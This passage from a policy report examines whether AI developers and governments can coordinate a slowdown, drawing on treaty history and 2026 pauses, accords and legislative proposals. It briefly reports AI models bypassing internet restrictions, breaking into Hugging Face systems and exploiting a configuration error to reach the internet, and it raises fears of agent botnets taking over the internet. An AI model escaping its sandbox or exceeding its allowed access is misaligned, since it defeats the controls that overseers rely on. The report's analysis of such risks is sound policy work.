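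The ban nevertheless helped to bring about an international agreement. American companies expected further restrictions at home, so they were better off with a treaty that also restricted their competitors. In 1986 the industry's lobby group and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. Domestic limits on AI companies might likewise give them a reason to support a joint agreement.

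The Montreal Protocol of 1987 put into practice several of the incentives that economists such as Barrett recommend:

- It took effect only when at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had joined, which they had by January 1989.
- Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products such as refrigerators that contained them.
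- Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1999. Members tightened the limits as the evidence became stronger and substitutes became available, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Every country in the United Nations has now ratified the treaty. Its members have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it controls, and its scientific advisers expected in 2023 that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

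In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the Montreal Protocol required all production to stop by 2010. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that at least 40–60% of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Air sampling had revealed the violation without factory inspections, but it took about six years.

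The ozone treaty was unusually easy to make work. A few companies produced most CFCs, and the largest could profit by selling the replacements. No country's security was threatened by falling a year behind in making refrigerants. AI also has few leading producers, and governments could withhold chips from countries that stay out of an agreement. But there is no available substitute for more capable AI, unless customers would accept safer versions of today's models.

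### Biologists who held back

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the risk. The American government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

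Berg's group asked scientists only to wait while they worked out how to use the technology safely, not to give it up. Scientists wanted to publish, so colleagues would have noticed a breach, and most depended on public grants that a government could withdraw. The work also offered little profit in 1974. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

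Biologists also came under pressure once there was a prize to win. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory that was racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it. The researchers destroyed the results and started again. The next year the new company Genentech won the race to make human insulin in bacteria, partly because it used chemically synthesised DNA, which the rules restricted less. While Western biologists debated precautions, the Soviet military's secret weapons programme, over which Asilomar had no influence, was setting out to use the same techniques to make pathogens more dangerous.

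The restraint on editing human embryos has lasted longer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR to edit embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Such edits can pass to later generations. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court jailed him for three years. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside his project has repeated it.

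Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that 70 countries have laws against creating gene-edited babies. The threat of prison discourages people from going first, but until recently the technology also offered little reason to try, because CRISPR could delete large stretches of DNA or even a whole chromosome. Two studies in 2026 used base editing, a more precise method that changes a single letter of DNA. One American specialist who had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier now thinks it could become possible.

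Companies have taken up embryo editing as the risks have fallen. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* lists three start-ups that were considering editing embryos for pregnancies in 2025. One closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Making babies this way is illegal in the United States, and Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider trials. Tie hopes to produce enough safety data to change that, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The bioethicist Alta Charo fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics move to countries with looser rules.

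Both groups of biologists held back most reliably while the technology was dangerous to its users or earned them little. AI already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year, and its worst dangers are still ahead. A company can therefore profit from selling its current models, while others may suffer most of the harm from a later disaster.

### How AI compares

The earlier technologies differed from AI in what people would lose by holding back and in how others could detect a breach.

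| Technology | Money at stake | How outsiders could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very little | Mainly through defectors |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Very little | Debris and shock waves, within days |
| CFCs | Substantial, but producers could sell substitutes | Air samples, within years |
| Recombinant DNA | Little in 1974, much more by 1978 | Published papers and colleagues |
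| Embryo editing | Little so far | Births, if somebody reveals them |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Chips and data centres show capacity but not its use |

AI combines large profits, poor visibility and the possibility of a decisive lead, which no earlier case did. It also moves faster. Negotiators took five years to get from the first nuclear test moratorium to a treaty, and thirteen years passed between the discovery that CFCs could harm ozone and the Montreal Protocol. Cheating on the protocol took six years to trace but did limited damage to the ozone layer. In AI, where rivals are only months apart, cheating that took that long to trace could decide the race.

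Agreement is possible even when a race moves quickly. The three nuclear powers stopped testing within months of proposing it, and finished the 1963 treaty quickly once they limited it to what they could verify. Breit set up his censorship committee in a few weeks. In each case they could act fast because they had already done much of the technical work or had an existing channel, such as the journals. AI developers and governments could prepare by testing inspection methods and agreeing on definitions before anyone is willing to sign.

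Famous cases are also a biased sample. The missile gap became a standard warning because American estimates of Soviet missiles were far too high, but a decade earlier American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet Union. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Secret breaches of agreements become known only if someone exposes them, so some treaties that seem to have worked may not have. Races that never started leave hardly any record, which makes restraint look rarer than it is.

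No one knows how the alternatives would have turned out. If Joliot had agreed to withhold his result in 1939, another laboratory might have published the same one within months. If the United States had kept its biological weapons, the Soviet Union might have expanded its programme further, or agreed to inspections in exchange for joint disarmament. These cases are better evidence about particular mechanisms, such as trade limits or bans on visible activities, than about how often rivals cooperate.

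## How AI companies and governments have tried to slow down together

Rivals can hold back together more easily if they share an interest in doing so, trust one another enough, can check that everyone is complying, and can penalize anyone who cheats. AI companies and governments have made joint promises and proposals since 2023, but none has yet met all four conditions.

### Promises made before 2026

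In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. It asked companies to let outsiders verify that they had stopped, and asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. Nobody had yet worked out how to verify a pause, and the leading companies did not think they needed one. Amodei still thinks a pause then would have been premature. The models of 2023 could not act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, so he compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI that July.

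The Biden administration obtained safety promises from fifteen leading AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies agreed to measures such as testing models before release, but the promises did not require any company to slow down.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, so the companies could make it without trusting one another. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether its models crossed it, and nobody could penalise a company that later chose a looser one. Such commitments are easy to revise, as Anthropic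 showed in February 2026 when it made its own promise to pause conditional.

### The calls of summer 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals did, and suggested "a global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. It gave few other details.

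Some readers doubted that Anthropic wanted a slowdown at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially only days earlier to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A share sale would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to look responsible, but no rival accepted its offer, so there is no way to tell whether it would have kept its side of a deal.

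In the same month, Amodei proposed a law requiring tests for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, a proposal that went further than an executive order Trump had issued, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The law would let the government check on companies and block dangerous models. A company whose models passed could still develop new ones as fast as it liked.

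In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies asked the American government only to support work on the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing required little sacrifice. Still, the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so senior people at four rival companies could see that the others wanted the option of slowing down.

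John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Players in an assurance game need something close to this to cooperate. But an employee's signature does not bind the employer, and the statement left governments to work out checking and penalties.

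Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also privately discussing a new industry body to set safety standards, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Washington Post. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had publicly proposed one in July.

### The September essay and Trump's refusal

Two events made the question of a joint slowdown more urgent. In July, OpenAI's models bypassed internet restrictions during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Three days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being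 responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary safety pause, coordinated with rival companies, at an OpenAI staff meeting.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

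- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic immediately committed itself to doing.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A common system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He considered full pacing or a pause the hardest.

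According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three of Dario Amodei's main rivals endorsed his essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis thought the direction was correct, although "the details need working through".

Their agreement is good evidence of a shared interest, since competitors rarely volunteer to slow down. Berkowitz suggests, less flatteringly, that supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. None of them announced how much they would slow down or by when, so nobody could later tell whether they had kept their word.

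Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States had to keep its lead over China and wrote on social media that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, but he wanted industry leaders to meet and agree on safeguards. Among Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries urged immediate action and Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

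Trump's refusal left the companies without protection from competition law, penalties for cheating, and negotiations with Beijing, which only a government could provide. But David Sacks pointed out that any company could still slow down by itself. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down, people would know that the two companies had only wanted rules that favoured them.

### The White House accord

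On September 29, about two weeks after calling AI companies' warnings a hoax, Trump signed a safety agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Executives from the five leading American developers and Nvidia also signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

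The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail. They agreed on dates for each layer at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | To monitor abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop models from getting into systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
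| Internal team | To check that the controls work and get faults corrected | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | To assess the controls independently | December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI, how much computing power they may use or how far they may automate research, so they could meet every deadline while speeding up development. This helps explain why companies that compete so hard were all willing to sign.

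The accord improves checking only a little. Each company chooses its own auditor, and it sets no common method of testing. The auditors are due to start a month before the companies have minimum standards for the controls being audited. On December 4, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), citing Semafor, reported that the signatories had still not fully defined the "critical areas" they would monitor. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned in September that until companies made their commitments firm and public, auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

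The accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment. A listed company might also face lawsuits if it misled investors about its compliance.

Supporters of the accord can point out that the Montreal Protocol also began modestly. The accord's six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. But the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, whereas companies that stay out of the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, lose nothing.

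### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. They established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) reported that Chinese state media had confirmed the agreement on a "hotline". Earlier that week, other world leaders had proposed establishing control over AI, but neither country joined the proposal.

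Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, but Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he did not want to open up American AI to China because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The dialogue has grown a little since then. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would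 restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

On Amodei's scale, these are the easy agreements. Neither government gives up anything it wants to do, so neither needs to trust or inspect the other much. A hotline can make a misunderstanding less likely, for instance if one country's AI agents attack the other's computers without anyone ordering it. It cannot verify a slowdown, because each side decides which incidents to report. A hotline could also help later negotiators. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they finished the test ban treaty, although fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to bring about both.

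### Pausing alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their own work without an agreement. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

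In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on October 1, but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A rival that wanted to match the pause and relied on public announcements would have learned about three weeks late that training had resumed.

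Anthropic has postponed pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is using the time to improve its security and its next model's alignment. It is holding back general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. On November 30 it also announced a 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table compares the pauses in training with a three-month lead over an American rival and a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

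| Pause | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least 42 days | 46% | 23% |

These shares are upper limits, because each company carried on with other work during its pause. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments on existing models, and the company can use the chips it had set aside for pretraining for other work. Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year, when it held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. But delaying a release reduces a company's sales and lets rivals catch up with its products, while its own researchers can keep using the model.

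The delays also look smaller beside the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before. At that speed, even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, which it does not, Anthropic would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors did not consider the delay a disaster, but it is poor evidence that they welcomed it. Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month.

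### Whether rivals followed

Other companies have copied the idea of outside scrutiny. Altman promised to bring evaluators into OpenAI, and the accord commits six companies to external audits. OpenAI has also published its perplexity scores.

There is little evidence that one company's pause has led another to pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, and two more models on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's November 30 statement proposes shared standards but does not adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait.

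These releases don't show that rivals sped up to take advantage. Companies finish most of the work on a model long before they release it, so Google would probably have released the same models whatever OpenAI and Anthropic did. To find out whether Google has changed its pace, someone would need the kind of access to its unreleased models that METR had at Anthropic.

OpenAI has complained that it lacked this information when it paused in September. A company in that position can tolerate a pause of days or weeks after a frightening incident, but it has much less reason to accept a long one because it cannot tell whether its rivals are using the time to get ahead.

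### Two proposals for a limit

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each described rules they wanted to bind all AI developers. Amodei proposed five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on progress when safety falls behind. OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards.

| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
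|---|---|---|
| New limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor, which an agency could extend | A limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could change as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| Condition for going further | Safety and security must improve before companies pass certain capability thresholds | Companies must show adequate safeguards at each threshold, and at the first one these should concern how well people can monitor the model |
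| Who or what would check | Government agencies or testers they license, and evaluators inside the companies | Perplexity and other tests, with no inspector named |
| Force | Federal law, which states could go beyond | Shared standards, with no enforcer named |

Amodei compares the compulsory wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait limits how often AI can help build better AI. If each model had to wait before working on the next, and everything else were instant, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

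Developers need months to produce a new generation of models, so a 14-day wait hardly slows them today. It would matter most if AI cut the rest of the process to a few weeks. A 90-day wait would have an effect sooner, because a company that trained a new frontier model every three months would always be doing its research with the previous model.

A fixed waiting period is easier to check than a capability threshold. But a company could continue after 90 days even if it had learned nothing useful, while a threshold would hold it back until its safeguards were good enough. Amodei's plan includes both. OpenAI's principles address the right problem by calling for shared standards so that more cautious companies do not suffer for their caution. But they do not specify who would choose the thresholds or what would happen to a company that crossed one.

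A law would help with three of the four conditions inside the United States. It would provide inspectors and penalties, and companies would need less trust in each other because all would face the same penalties. It would not directly affect Chinese developers, so Amodei also supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that are meant to preserve the American lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly supports two more of Amodei's positions, that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

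### The objections

Some critics think the proposals serve the companies that make them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without mentioning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Sacks suspects that the companies also fear lawsuits, since they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

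A speed limit could protect the leading companies by making them harder to overtake. But Amodei's rules would fall mainly on frontier companies, including his own, and a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask to remain subject to state laws and lawsuits. If Sacks is right about liability, that strengthens the case that the companies have a real interest in caution, since a wish to avoid lawsuits would also lead them to slow down.

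Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides when its security work is good enough and which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this complaint by publishing the relevant dates and the disputed cases.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a permanent ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads both a race to superintelligence and a race to better safety practices, but that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself calls fully automated self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

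A ban would not depend on how well companies used a waiting period, but it would be much harder to agree on and enforce. Companies would have to give up what they are competing to build, and inspectors would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone built it. Governments would also need other countries to join, because a permanent ban would outlast any American lead.

The objection about China is weaker against a short wait than against a ban. If the best Chinese models are eight or nine months behind the best unreleased American ones, a 90-day wait would still leave American researchers working with AI five or six months ahead of their Chinese counterparts' models. Trump believes the lead is at least a year, which makes it harder for him to argue that the country cannot spare three months. The objection gets stronger if lawmakers combine several limits, or if Chinese companies need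 the American models less than most estimates suggest.

Rather than wait for Congress, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco on November 12 to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order would bind all five companies whether or not they trusted each other, but it would not apply to Chinese developers.

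Like the consumers who sued in September over the alleged slowdown pact, these plaintiffs use executives' public statements as evidence. Company lawyers now have a reason to discourage executives from discussing either the danger or a joint response. That silence would make it harder for rivals to learn whether the others are willing to hold back.
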